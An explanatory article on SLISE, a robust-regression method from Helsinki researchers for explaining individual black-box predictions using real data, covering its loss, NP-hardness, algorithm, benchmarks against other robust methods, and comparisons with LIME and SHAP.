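# SLISE: explaining black-box predictions with robust regression on real data

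## What problem does SLISE address?

SLISE (Sparse Linear Subset Explanations) is a method for explaining individual predictions of machine-learning models whose workings a person cannot follow. Five researchers in Helsinki developed it and described it in papers published in 2019, 2022 and 2023. It uses a form of linear regression that looks for the largest part of a dataset on which one simple linear model closely approximates the outputs under study.

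In *Explaining any black box model using real data*, Björklund, Henelius and colleagues (2023) used SLISE to explain why a neural network labelled a particular image of a handwritten digit as a 2. They had trained the network, which has three convolutional and pooling layers followed by two fully connected layers, on 28 × 28 greyscale images from EMNIST, a public collection of handwritten characters. They gave SLISE a set of real digit images, half of which the network had labelled as 2s, along with the network's probability that each image was a 2. SLISE returned a linear model and the subset of those images on which the linear model holds.

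The linear model has one coefficient per pixel, so it can be drawn as a picture. Dark pixels along the bottom of the image count in favour of a 2, and dark pixels in the middle, where most 2s are empty, count against it. The researchers drew a horizontal line at the bottom of an otherwise blank image to check whether they had understood the network. The network gave it a 66.3% probability of being a 2 and 25.5% of being a 6. This is decent evidence that the bottom stroke affects the network's prediction, though it tests only one feature.

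The subset consists of real digits that a user can inspect. In an earlier version of the experiment, Björklund, Henelius and colleagues (*Sparse Robust Regression for Explaining Classifiers*, 2019) found a 1 and an 8 in the subset. The coefficients show why the 8 has a higher probability of being a 2 (0.188) than the 1 does (0.043). Some 2s shaped like a Z and some 6s shaped like an L fell outside the subset. The explanation does not apply to those images because the network's output for them does not follow the linear model.

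### Explaining a model from the outside

A black-box model is a trained model whose outputs people can observe without being able to follow how it produces them. Large neural networks are the usual example, but a random forest of 500 decision trees is also a black box, even though a person can read each tree on its own. People use such models because they are often more accurate than simple ones.

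High accuracy on test data can lead users to trust a classifier that relies on irrelevant features. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. Explanations of its individual predictions showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to the atheism class.

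One remedy is to use models simple enough to understand directly instead of black boxes. Another is to explain the black box afterwards. A global explanation describes the whole model, for instance by ranking the inputs it uses most. A local explanation is a simple account of why the model made one particular prediction. The two can differ because a feature that matters across the dataset may be irrelevant to that prediction.

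SLISE gives local explanations, as do LIME and SHAP, the two established methods its developers compare it with. All three are post-hoc, meaning they work on a finished model and leave it unchanged. They are also model-agnostic because they need only the model's inputs and outputs, so the same procedure works for a neural network or a random forest. Each fits a linear surrogate model to imitate the black-box model's outputs. The surrogate always loses some of that model's behaviour, because a few coefficients cannot reproduce it everywhere.

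### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. It begins by rewriting the item as a list of parts that are either present or absent. In a text the parts are words, and in a photograph they are super-pixels, contiguous patches of similar pixels. LIME then makes altered copies of the item by switching off parts at random, so that a word disappears or a patch turns grey, and it queries the black-box model on every copy. Each copy z receives a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original item x:

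π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The width σ determines how quickly the weight falls off. LIME then fits a linear model g to the black-box outputs f(z) by minimising the weighted sum of squared errors, Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))². To keep the result short, it allows at most K non-zero coefficients and selects them with the lasso, a regression penalty that pushes many coefficients to exactly zero. For a model that diagnoses flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

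Tables of numbers have to be altered differently, because a value such as blood pressure can't simply be removed. LIME typically draws new values from a normal distribution based on the training data and sorts each variable into four bins.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) treats a prediction as a sum to divide among the features. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) start from a base value, the expected prediction when none of the item's features are known. They then reveal the features one at a time and credit each with the resulting change in the expected prediction. The credit depends on the order, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders to get the Shapley value. According to the textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, the Shapley value dates from a 1953 paper on cooperative games, and Štrumbelj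 and Kononenko brought it to machine learning in 2010.

A classifier with two inputs is enough to show the arithmetic. In a toy example of 2019, Björklund and colleagues list the probability of a high income that a classifier assigns to four kinds of people:

| | Low education | High education |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Old | 0.22 | 0.61 |

Suppose the task is to explain the 0.61, with a young person of low education as the background. Changing age first raises the probability from 0.07 to 0.22, a gain of 0.15, and changing education then adds the remaining 0.39. In the other order, education adds 0.24 and age adds 0.30. The averages are 0.225 for age and 0.315 for education, which sum to the full difference of 0.54.

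With M features the same average is

φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (M − |T| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

where the sum runs over every set T of features that leaves out feature i, and v(T) is the expected prediction when only the features in T are known. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other way of dividing the prediction satisfies three conditions at once. The contributions must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get nothing, and a feature's share must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

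Most models cannot accept an input with missing values, so the features not yet revealed need replacement values. Kernel SHAP uses a fixed background value, such as a grey pixel, while Sampling SHAP draws values from the dataset. Both variants use only a sample of the possible feature sets, because the number of sets doubles with each added feature.

Kernel SHAP also shows how close the two methods are. Lundberg and Lee found that a weighted linear regression of LIME's kind yields the Shapley values if a copy that keeps k of the M features gets the weight

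(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. The formula is symmetric: a copy that keeps a single feature weighs as much as a copy that lacks a single one, and both weigh more than a copy that keeps half. LIME's weights favour copies near the original instead. SHAP's formula also gives infinite weight to the unaltered item, which forces the surrogate to match the prediction under explanation. LIME has no such constraint, and its surrogate can miss that prediction.

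Anyone who builds a local surrogate must decide which points count as the item's neighbourhood and how to fit the simple model to them. Both questions are central to Björklund and colleagues' 2019 paper. LIME and SHAP fill the neighbourhood with altered copies of the item, most of which never occurred in any dataset, and objections to this practice form a large part of the paper's argument. Choosing a neighbourhood is also difficult because increasing σ, the kernel width in LIME, can change the explanation, and because it is hard to define a sensible distance between images.

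### Items that do not fit count as outliers

SLISE answers both questions in one step, using an idea from statistics. Linear regression predicts a number, the response, by multiplying each input by a coefficient and adding up the results. The residual is the actual response minus the predicted one. Ordinary least squares, the standard method, picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. Squaring gives large residuals great influence, so one outlier, an item that does not follow the pattern of the rest, can ruin the fit.

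SLISE addresses robust regression, which is regression designed so that outliers do not distort the fitted model. For example, least squares fits a line with a slope of 1 to the five points on y = x at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Changing the last response from 4 to 24 raises the slope to 5, and the new line misses three of the four unchanged points by 4 or more. SLISE limits the effect of outliers with an error tolerance ε, the largest residual an item may have and still count as fitted. Björklund, Henelius and colleagues (2022), in *Robust regression via error tolerance*, picture the tolerance as a corridor around the line, and SLISE looks for the corridor that contains the most items. With ε = 0.5, the corridor around y = x contains four of the five points, and the fifth has no effect on the line.

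Two changes turn this into an explanation method. The response is the black-box model's output instead of a measured value, and the line must pass exactly through the item being explained. Items within the tolerance form the subset, and SLISE treats all the others as outliers. Finding the largest subset exactly is computationally hard.

In a SLISE explanation, outliers are items on which the black-box model behaves differently than it does on the subset, and a local explanation should be expected to leave them out. These items may be sound data, whereas an outlier in ordinary data analysis is suspect, perhaps a typing error or a faulty sensor reading. In the 2023 paper, Björklund and colleagues describe them as vertical outliers, the statistical term for points whose response lies off the line, whatever their inputs.

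The neighbourhood in SLISE is the subset of items for which the linear model predicts the network's output to within a tolerance ε, rather than a region around the item being explained. No distance measure is necessary, and two images that differ in most of their pixels can belong to the same subset. The user sets ε to control how local the explanation is. A smaller ε generally gives a smaller subset and a more specific explanation.

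SLISE selects items by how well the line fits them, so a close fit inside the subset is guaranteed and is not evidence that the explanation is good. The subset's size and membership are more informative. In the five-point example, a line forced through the altered point can come within 0.5 of only one other point, so the explanation covers two of the five items and deserves little confidence as a general account. Membership matters especially for classifiers. If every image in the subset were a 2, the coefficients could not show what separates 2s from other digits. Björklund and colleagues raised this problem in 2019 and reported that it did not occur in their EMNIST tests.

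### The researchers and the three papers

Andreas Henelius and Kai Puolamäki had worked on explaining classifiers since 2014, at first with global methods. In *Interpreting Classifiers through Attribute Interactions in Datasets*, Henelius, Puolamäki and Ukkonen (2017) presented ASTRID, which finds groups of features that a classifier uses jointly. It shuffles feature values among items of the same class while keeping each candidate group together, trains a new classifier on the shuffled data and checks whether accuracy drops. They applied it to a support vector machine that distinguished Republicans from Democrats by their voting records on 16 political issues. The classifier used relations among nine of the issues and used the other seven individually. ASTRID describes a classifier as a whole and breaks up real records to do so, whereas SLISE explains single predictions and leaves the records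 intact.

The team introduced SLISE at the Discovery Science conference in 2019, in a paper that covered both robust regression and explanation. They later split that work into two journal articles. The regression article, published in *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery* in 2022, added further proofs, new ways of choosing the algorithm's starting point and a broader comparison with other robust methods. The explanation article, published in *Frontiers in Computer Science* in 2023, added the numerical comparison with LIME and SHAP. The word "Explanations" in the method's name comes from its use in explaining predictions, although the algorithm is a general regression method.

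All three papers have the same five authors. Anton Björklund is the first author of each and ran the experiments for the 2023 article. Henelius and Emilia Oikarinen worked with him on the method from the first paper onwards. Kimmo Kallonen of the Helsinki Institute of Physics supplied expertise in particle physics, the field of one of the main test cases. Puolamäki, the last author, is a professor of computer science and atmospheric sciences whose doctorate, according to his *Biography*, was in theoretical physics. He also supervised Björklund's doctoral thesis, which covered both robust regression and local explanation. Björklund defended it in May 2024, according to the University of Helsinki's *Anton Björklund defends his PhD thesis on Interpretable and explainable machine learning* (2024).

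## How does SLISE find the largest subset that a linear model fits?

SLISE turns the search for the largest subset into the minimisation of one formula, the loss. For n items with residuals r and a linear model with coefficients α₁ to α_d, the loss is

Loss = Σ (r² / n − ε²) + λ Σ |αⱼ|

The first sum covers only the items with r² ≤ ε², so items outside this tolerance add nothing to the loss. Each item within the tolerance lowers the loss by ε², minus a small penalty for its residual. The second sum covers all d coefficients.

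With λ = 0, the size of the subset takes priority over the closeness of the fit. Each fitted item lowers the loss by ε² and raises it by its squared residual divided by n. Each squared residual is at most ε², and there are at most n fitted items, so the residuals together raise the loss by at most ε². Fitting one more item lowers it by that same amount. A model that fits more items therefore never has a higher loss than one that fits fewer, and in practice the residuals only matter when comparing models that fit equally many.

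For the points (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 10) and (5, 11), with ε = 0.5 and a line through the origin, least squares gives a slope of 1.98. That line passes above the first three points and below the other two, missing each by at least 0.98, so its loss is 0. A slope of 1 fits the first three points exactly, for a loss of 3 × (0 − 0.25) = −0.75, and no slope brings more than three points within the tolerance. A slope of 1.1 also keeps those three within the tolerance, but their residuals raise the loss to about −0.72.

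The penalty can change this order. With λ = 1 in the same example, a slope of 0 has the lowest loss, even though it fits no point. Fitting every item perfectly would lower the loss by nε², here 1.25, before the penalty is added, so λ must be small compared with that amount for SLISE to return the largest subset. Björklund and colleagues proved their result about subset size for a version of the problem that caps the sum of absolute coefficients instead of penalizing it.

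### Why an exact solution is impractical

Minimising the loss involves deciding which items to leave out, and the number of possible choices doubles with each added item. The 2019 and 2022 papers both prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. The proof sets ε and λ to 0. An item then counts as fitted only if the model predicts it exactly, which makes each item a linear equation in the coefficients. The task becomes satisfying as many of these equations as possible, a known NP-hard problem.

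This argument has a small gap, because the formula gives every model a loss of 0 at ε = 0. The proof really concerns the number of fitted items. Chin, Cai and Neumann (2018) fill the gap in *Robust Fitting in Computer Vision* by proving that finding the model that fits the most items within a positive tolerance is also NP-hard.

Björklund and colleagues also show that the problem becomes polynomial in n if the number of variables, d, stays fixed. It is enough to go through every set of d + 1 items, find the model with the smallest maximum residual on that set, and count how many items in the whole dataset it fits. This is impractical, since 10,000 items and 10 variables give about 2.5 × 10³⁶ such sets. Good approximations are also hard to find. For exact equations, they cite a result that rules out any efficient algorithm with an approximation guarantee better than a certain power of n.

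### How many outliers the fit can withstand

The breakdown value of a regression method is the smallest fraction of corrupted items that can make the fitted model arbitrarily wrong. For least squares it is 1/n, since one bad item is enough. Alfons, Croux and Gelper (2013), in *Sparse least trimmed squares regression for analyzing high-dimensional large data sets*, proved that the lasso also has a breakdown value of 1/n. Replacing its squared residuals with absolute ones, or with any other convex loss, does not change this.

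According to a theorem in the 2022 article, the exact SLISE problem has a breakdown value of 0.5, the highest that any method can guarantee without prior information about the data. The proof begins with n clean items that all lie within ε of one linear model. An adversary then replaces some of them with arbitrary values. The original model still fits every untouched item, so SLISE can choose a model that relies on the replacements only if there are at least as many replacements as untouched items, which means replacing at least half the dataset.

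The proof does not cover models that fit a mixture of clean and corrupted items. Suppose four items lie at (0, 0) and six at (1, 1), and the line must pass through the origin. If an adversary moves four of the six to (1, 1000), a slope of 1,000 fits eight items, while a slope of 1 fits six. Corrupting 40% of the data is enough here because an item with the value 0 does not constrain the slope. Word counts are similar data, since most of them are 0.

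The premise that all clean items fit one linear model matters more for explanations. A neural network's outputs need not satisfy it, and a local explanation must also pass through one chosen item. If the best model fits only 40% of the items, an adversary who moves half of those (20% of the dataset) onto another line makes that line fit as many items as the original model still does. Even in uncorrupted data, when two patterns cover nearly equal numbers of items, a small change can decide which one SLISE returns.

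The method most similar to SLISE is least trimmed squares (LTS), which also fits a model to part of the data. The user chooses the subset's size h in advance, and LTS looks for the h items with the smallest sum of squared residuals. Alfons and colleagues added the lasso penalty to get sparse LTS and showed that its breakdown value is (n − h + 1)/n. They suggest setting h to three quarters of the items, which gives a breakdown value of about 25%.

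In the five-point example, LTS with h = 3 finds the slope of 1. With h = 4, it must include an outlier, and the best four-point fit leaves out (3, 3) and has a slope of 2.17. SLISE doesn't require guessing the number of outliers, but a poor choice of ε distorts the fit in a similar way. At ε = 3, all five points can fit within the corridor, and SLISE returns the least-squares slope of 1.98.

### The algorithm

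Gradient methods cannot minimise the loss directly because an item's contribution jumps as its residual crosses ε. SLISE softens the jump with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, and gives each item the weight

1 / (1 + exp(−β(ε² − r²)))

The number β sets the steepness of the curve. When β = 0, every item has a weight of 0.5 and the problem amounts to lasso regression on the whole dataset, which is convex and so has no poor local minima. As β grows, the curve approaches the original step and poor local minima appear. SLISE therefore raises β in stages and starts each stage from the previous solution, which is called graduated optimisation. It stops at β = 20/ε², where an item with a residual of 0.9ε has a weight of 0.98 and one with a residual of 1.1ε has a weight of 0.01.

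The 2019 version started from the least-squares fit to the full dataset, including outliers. For the 2022 article, Björklund and colleagues compared four starting points: least squares, the lasso, a model with all coefficients at zero, and the best of 500 random candidates. The algorithm makes each candidate by fitting least squares to a few randomly drawn items, then keeps the candidate with the lowest smoothed loss.

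A candidate is most useful when its items include no outliers, and that becomes unlikely as the number of variables grows, since each fit then needs more items. With more than 10 variables, SLISE first compresses the sampled data to 10 dimensions by principal component analysis, which replaces the variables with a few combinations that keep most of the variation. If half of the dataset consists of outliers, the chance that at least one of 500 samples of 10 items is clean is

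1 − (1 − 0.5¹⁰)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

A sample with one outlier can still lead to a good solution. On the test datasets, none of the four starting points stood out in loss or running time. The researchers recommend random candidates because, in an example they constructed, a cluster of outliers trapped the other three starting points.

At each stage, the optimiser OWL-QN adjusts the coefficients. It is a quasi-Newton method, which estimates the curvature of the loss from recent gradients, and it is built to handle the absolute-value penalty. SLISE then picks the next β so that an approximation ratio K equals 1.15. If the current model is the best one at the present β, its score at the next β is at least 1/1.15, or 87%, of the best score possible there. The score is the loss with its sign reversed and the penalty left out. These small steps keep successive solutions close together. The R source file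 *R/optimisation.R* also sets a minimum step, which limits the number of stages to 2,000. OWL-QN runs for up to 300 iterations per stage and 1,200 in the final run.

Björklund and colleagues derive a further bound linking the smoothed problem to the exact one. For the model that minimises the smoothed loss, they define a matching tolerance ε*, which can differ from the user's ε. At ε*, the best possible score is at most log n + 1 times the model's score. This factor is about 10 for 10,000 items, so the guarantee is weak. It also does not cover the best solution at the user's ε, and it assumes that the optimiser finds the global minimum of the smoothed loss, whereas SLISE guarantees only a local minimum. Because of these limits, the evidence for the algorithm comes mainly from experiments.

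In 2019, Björklund and colleagues gave SLISE's running time as O(nd²p), where p is the number of iterations. The 2022 article gives O(ndp), plus the time for the starting fit, so doubling the number of variables should roughly double the running time instead of quadrupling it. The earlier calculation multiplied the time to evaluate the loss by the time for an OWL-QN step, but the two should be added, so the lower figure comes from a corrected analysis and not from a faster optimiser.

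### Choosing ε and λ

Users have to set ε and λ for each dataset. If the application implies a largest acceptable error, Björklund and colleagues recommend using it as ε. Otherwise, users can try several values and compare the subset sizes. A subset of 50% of the data is meant to maximize robustness, and 75% is reasonable when there are few outliers. The researchers used 30% in their own tests to make the problem harder, and they suggest that explanations may also need a small ε. Users can also plot the residuals. If the interval from −ε to ε includes the tails of the distribution as well as its peak, ε may be too large.

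The table gives the tolerances that produced these subset sizes on six real datasets, and the median running time for the 30% subsets. The responses are centred on the median and divided by the median absolute deviation to put them on a common scale. For the timings, the researchers drew 10,000 items at random from each of the larger datasets.

| Dataset | Items | Variables | ε for 75% | ε for 50% | ε for 30% | Median time (s) |
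|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student grades | 1,044 | 40 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 1.9 |
| Air quality | 6,941 | 11 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 11.8 |
| Superconductivity | 21,263 | 81 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 35.4 |
| Particle jets | 260,000 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 15.9 |
| IMDB film reviews | 25,000 | 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 325.4 |
| EMNIST digits | 40,000 | 672 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 312.4 |

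Running time depends on more than the size of the data. The student and particle-jet runs each handled a table of about 40,000 numbers, but the particle-jet run took eight times as long. A five-minute delay would be noticeable to someone waiting for one explanation of an image or a review.

The 2022 article recommends scaling λ in proportion to nε², and its experiments use 10⁻⁴ × nε². It gives no rule for choosing λ to get a particular number of non-zero coefficients. According to its documentation (2023), the R function *slise.fit* sets λ to 0 by default and requires the user to supply ε. The documentation strongly advises normalising the data because the penalty treats all coefficients alike, but the function does not rescale ε, so a user who switches normalisation on must choose ε in the normalised units.

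### Tests against other robust methods

In the 2022 article, Björklund and colleagues compared SLISE with five other methods and with ordinary lasso as a non-robust baseline. They ran sparse LTS with h set to half the items, its most robust sensible setting. RANSAC, a method popular in computer vision, fits models to random samples and extends the sample that looks free of outliers. They gave it 20,000 trials and the same tolerance as SLISE. The other three methods were SMDM and MTE-lasso, which build on likelihood estimates, and conquer, a fast form of quantile regression. They used the six datasets in the table and synthetic data in which one linear model generates 40% of the responses and six others generate 10% each.

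The researchers stopped any run on the synthetic data after 1,000 seconds. With 100 variables and a growing number of items, SLISE took about as long as the other robust methods. With 10,000 items and a growing number of variables, it was faster than all of them except conquer, which was almost as fast as the lasso. On the small real datasets, SLISE took about as long as most methods or a few seconds longer. On superconductivity, IMDB and EMNIST, it was much faster than every robust method except conquer. SLISE compared even better in the 2019 tests, where it was the only robust method to finish a dataset of 10,000 items and 1,000 variables within ten minutes, but those tests did not include conquer.

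Conquer was fast but less resistant to outliers. The researchers corrupted a growing share of a synthetic dataset that followed a single linear model, fitted each method to the result and measured its error on the clean version. When they created vertical outliers by replacing the response with a random value around 10, SLISE and sparse LTS tolerated the largest shares of outliers. They created leverage points, which have unusual inputs instead of unusual responses, by replacing the input values in the same way. The lasso and MTE-lasso failed as soon as leverage points were added, and conquer and RANSAC failed at slightly larger shares. SMDM, SLISE and sparse LTS kept their errors low up to larger shares still. SLISE was thus not clearly more robust than sparse LTS, but it was faster on data with many variables.

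The researchers also added vertical outliers to the real datasets, and SLISE withstood at least 50% outliers every time. RANSAC did well on the particle jets and the air-quality data but failed on datasets with even a moderate number of variables, because its random samples almost always contained an outlier. These results are good evidence that SLISE withstands haphazard corruption, but weaker evidence for the theorem, which allows an adversary to line up all the outliers on one rival linear model. The outliers in these tests had random responses, with a spread several times wider than the tolerance. Some competing methods were too slow to run on IMDB and EMNIST, the two datasets with the most variables, so the comparison there is incomplete.

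In tenfold cross-validation on data without added outliers, SLISE and most of the other robust methods predicted about as well as the lasso.

A last experiment computed the SLISE loss of every method's model. SLISE had the lowest loss around the tolerance it was fitted with, and sparse LTS came very close on superconductivity and EMNIST. Since only SLISE optimises this loss directly, the result mainly confirms that the optimiser works. Nobody knows the true minimum for these datasets, so the test cannot measure how far SLISE's loss is above it.

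### Software

The researchers have released SLISE as free software for R and Python under the MIT licence. The R package is at version 2.2.0 in the documentation *edahelsinki/slise* (2023) and installs from GitHub. It accepts a separate weight for each item, which the 2022 article had listed as future work. The repository index Ecosyste.ms lists no open issues for the R code and no changes to it in more than two years.

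The Python package installs with "pip install slise" and uses Numba, a compiler that speeds up numerical Python code. In December 2026, the latest version on the package index PyPI was 2.2.4, released on 11 May 2024 according to piwheels.

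## Why build an explanation only from real data?

To explain a prediction, SLISE runs its regression algorithm unchanged on the black-box model's outputs. Björklund and colleagues point out that because SLISE doesn't use the true labels, users can also explain predictions on newly collected, unlabelled data.

A linear model can predict values outside the 0 to 1 range of a classifier's probabilities, so the researchers convert each probability p to its logit, log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at p = 0.5 and about 2.2 at p = 0.9. The tolerance ε therefore covers a wider range of probabilities near 0.5 than near 0 or 1. On unscaled logits, an ε of 0.6 (the value in their 2023 digit example) allows surrogate predictions from 0.35 to 0.65 when the network's output is 0.5, but only from 0.91 to 0.97 when it is 0.95.

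The last step subtracts the explained item's inputs and response from those of every item. This moves the explained item to the origin, where a linear model without an intercept always predicts 0, so the fit passes through that item whatever the coefficients are.

### Reading an explanation

In one of the 2023 examples, a random forest predicted a fuel efficiency of 20.8 miles per gallon for a car. The researchers normalised each variable by subtracting its median and dividing by its median absolute deviation. They set ε to 0.2 and λ to 0.1.

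| Variable | Car's normalised value | Coefficient | Term | Importance in the forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −0.918 | −0.382 | 0.351 | 276 |
| Cylinders | 0.000 | −0.198 | 0.000 | 158 |
| Displacement | −0.258 | −0.099 | 0.025 | 242 |
| Quarter-mile time | −0.882 | 0.097 | −0.086 | 31 |
| Horsepower | −0.168 | −0.044 | 0.007 | 184 |
| Axle ratio | 0.291 | 0.044 | 0.012 | 68 |
| Manual gearbox | 1.000 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 11 |

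Three more variables had coefficients of exactly zero. Each term is the car's value times the coefficient, so for weight it is −0.918 × −0.382 = 0.351. The coefficient is negative because heavier cars get lower predictions, and the term is positive because this car is lighter than the median. The number of cylinders has the second-largest coefficient, but its term is zero because this car has the median number. The quarter-mile time has the largest negative term because the car accelerates quickly, which goes with lower predicted efficiency.

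The last column measures how much the forest uses each variable overall. Displacement ranks second by this measure, but its SLISE coefficient is only about a quarter of weight's. The two variables are correlated, and the lasso penalty tends to favour one variable from a correlated group, so a small coefficient is weak evidence that the forest ignores displacement. For images, where neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, the researchers add a ridge penalty on the squared coefficients, which spreads the coefficients more evenly across pixels.

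Explanations can also expose a classifier's mistakes. A support vector machine classified a film review containing the phrase "not bad" as negative. SLISE gave negative weights to "bad" and "couldn't", which suggests that the classifier did not account for the negation.

### The argument against artificial inputs

Real data usually lie on the data manifold, a small part of the space of possible inputs. Randomly chosen pixels, for example, almost never form a digit. A black-box model learns from data on the manifold and can rely on patterns that hold only there. It still produces outputs for inputs off the manifold, but its training does not make those outputs reliable. Björklund and colleagues conclude that explanations built from such outputs may be arbitrary. Sampled neighbourhoods can also be exploited to produce misleading explanations.

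Their 2023 paper illustrates the problem with a dataset in which every item lies near one of two parallel lines, x₂ = −1 and x₂ = +1. Two models can classify all these items equally well but have different decision boundaries in the empty space around the lines. A method that samples points there may find x₂ important for one model but not the other, even though the models agree on all the data.

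In physics, artificial items may also be impossible. The researchers' example is a classifier of particle jets, the sprays of particles from a high-energy collision. Randomly changing a jet's properties can violate the conservation of energy. Sampling only valid jets would require detailed physical knowledge or another machine-learning model, which would itself need explaining. SLISE avoids this by using existing jets. These jets are simulated, so "real" here means that the process that generated them follows the laws of physics.

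### The income example

Björklund and colleagues used the income classifier described earlier to argue in 2019 that even a simple model needs its data for a proper explanation. The classifier is a logistic regression,

p = σ(−2.53 + 1.73 × education + 1.26 × age)

where σ is the sigmoid function and both inputs are 0 or 1. The task is to explain the prediction for an old professor in a dataset of mostly highly educated people. LIME identifies education as the most important attribute, and education does have the larger coefficient. SLISE identifies age. The researchers consider LIME's answer misleading, since education barely varies in this dataset and so reveals little about who is likely to have a high income.

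The paper gives no counts for the dataset, so this example uses invented ones: 50 young and 48 old people with high education, and 2 old people with low education. The person whose prediction is being explained is old and highly educated, and ε is 0.1. A surrogate with the classifier's own two coefficients fits all 100 people. A surrogate that uses only age fits 98, all except the two with low education.

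With λ = 0, the default in 2019, the full model has a loss of −1.00 and age alone has −0.98, so SLISE returns both coefficients, and the one for education is larger. With λ = 0.05, the full model's loss rises to about −0.85, while age alone has about −0.92, so SLISE returns only age. Age alone is best for any λ between roughly 0.012 and 0.4. SLISE's explanation therefore depends on the sparsity penalty as well as on real data.

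SLISE's explanation also depends on whose prediction it explains. For one of the two people with low education, the full model still has a loss of about −0.85 at λ = 0.05, and no model with a single coefficient gets below about −0.50, so SLISE reports education as well as age. If a feature rarely varies, SLISE drops it for a person with the usual value but may keep it for someone with an unusual one.

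SHAP can also identify age as the main factor in the professor's logit if its replacement values are drawn from the same 100 people. For a linear model, each contribution is the coefficient times the difference between the person's value and the average. Age gets 1.26 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.63 and education gets 1.73 × (1 − 0.98) = 0.03. Every combination of values that SHAP evaluates for the professor also occurs in the dataset, so the example cannot show that artificial items do harm. The result here depends on the replacement values reflecting the data.

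### True to the model or true to the data

Another example from 2019 shows what a user might miss when an explanation relies only on real data. The researchers explained a logistic regression's prediction for a film review, and LIME listed "street" among the important words, while SLISE concentrated on "great", "fun" and "enjoy". They consider "street" a poor discriminator because it occurs in only 2.6% of reviews, but the regression did give it a positive coefficient, so LIME's explanation was accurate on this point. A developer looking for irrelevant features in the model would want to know about that coefficient, just as Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to know about "Posting" in their newsgroup classifier.

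The rarity of "street" does not fully explain why SLISE left it out. The explained review contains the word and nearly all the others do not, so its coefficient affects the predicted difference between this review and almost every other one. SLISE can omit the word only if the error tolerance ε is large enough to cover that effect or the coefficients of other words make up for it.

Researchers have debated the same issue for Shapley values, where the question is how to choose replacement values for unknown features. Marginal (or interventional) Shapley values draw the replacements without regard to the known features, which can create unrealistic items. Conditional (or observational) Shapley values draw only replacements that are plausible given the known features.

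Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal approach. They regard a model as a physical system whose inputs cause its output, so they argue for measuring an input's effect by changing it and leaving the others alone. In their example, two features are always equal, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model outputs the first, f = x₁. When both features are 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average. The marginal approach assigns all 0.5 to x₁, while the conditional approach assigns 0.25 to each feature, even though the model never uses x₂.

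Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue against marginal values because they can differ between models that behave the same on real data. In the example above, a model that outputs x₂ instead of x₁ would give the same output for every real item. The conditional values are the same for both models, but with marginal values all the credit moves from x₁ to x₂. Frye and colleagues also trained a neural network on census records to predict income, then trained a second version to depend less on a person's sex. The two made the same prediction for 98.5% of the records. The marginal value for sex was zero in the second version, while the conditional values were similar in both.

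They also tested both approaches on artificial data with a known answer. Each item had 20 features, and the outliers broke a pattern that the first five features followed in all other items. An isolation forest, a tree-based method for detecting outliers, found every outlier. Marginal values failed to rank those five features highest in about a quarter of cases when there was little noise and in two thirds when there was more. Conditional values made far fewer errors. This is good evidence that marginal values can misidentify what makes an item unusual, but weaker evidence about the forest's own workings, since the correct answer came from how the researchers generated the data.

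The tests by Janzing and colleagues have the opposite bias. They used linear models and defined each feature's true contribution as its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. That is the formula for marginal values in a linear model, so the marginal approach was bound to do better.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the application. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, then set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their averages, one at a time. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk much more than following the conditional one. Marginal values are therefore more useful to an applicant who wants a different decision from this particular model. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes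 and fitted a lasso model to it. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes, because they also give credit to genes that the lasso left out but that are correlated with ones it kept. Chen and colleagues still judge that being true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI.

Like the conditional approach, SLISE evaluates the model only on real items, but its lasso penalty doesn't share credit in the same way. In the example with two equal features, any two non-negative coefficients that add up to 1 fit every item and have the same lasso penalty. Adding a ridge penalty makes both coefficients 0.5. Neither version can show that the model uses only x₁, because the two features are equal in every real item.

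This undermines the 2023 paper's claim that SLISE coefficients describe how changing an input would affect the prediction. In this example, changing x₂ alone would have no effect, whatever its coefficient. The claim is more reliable when the features vary independently in the data. When features are strongly correlated, a SLISE coefficient describes a pattern in the model's outputs and is poor evidence about the effect of changing one feature alone.

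Both positions still have support in more recent work. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) is close to SLISE's position. When the aim is to understand a model on the data it normally handles, the paper defines an attribution as valid only if it comes from the unmodified dataset. This definition requires real data from the start, so it won't persuade someone with a different aim. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) similarly treats unrealistic inputs as a real drawback when the question is which features carry information in the observed data, rather than what happens when someone changes those features.

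In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and propose that researchers report theirs. Marginal and conditional values agree in general only if the features are independent.

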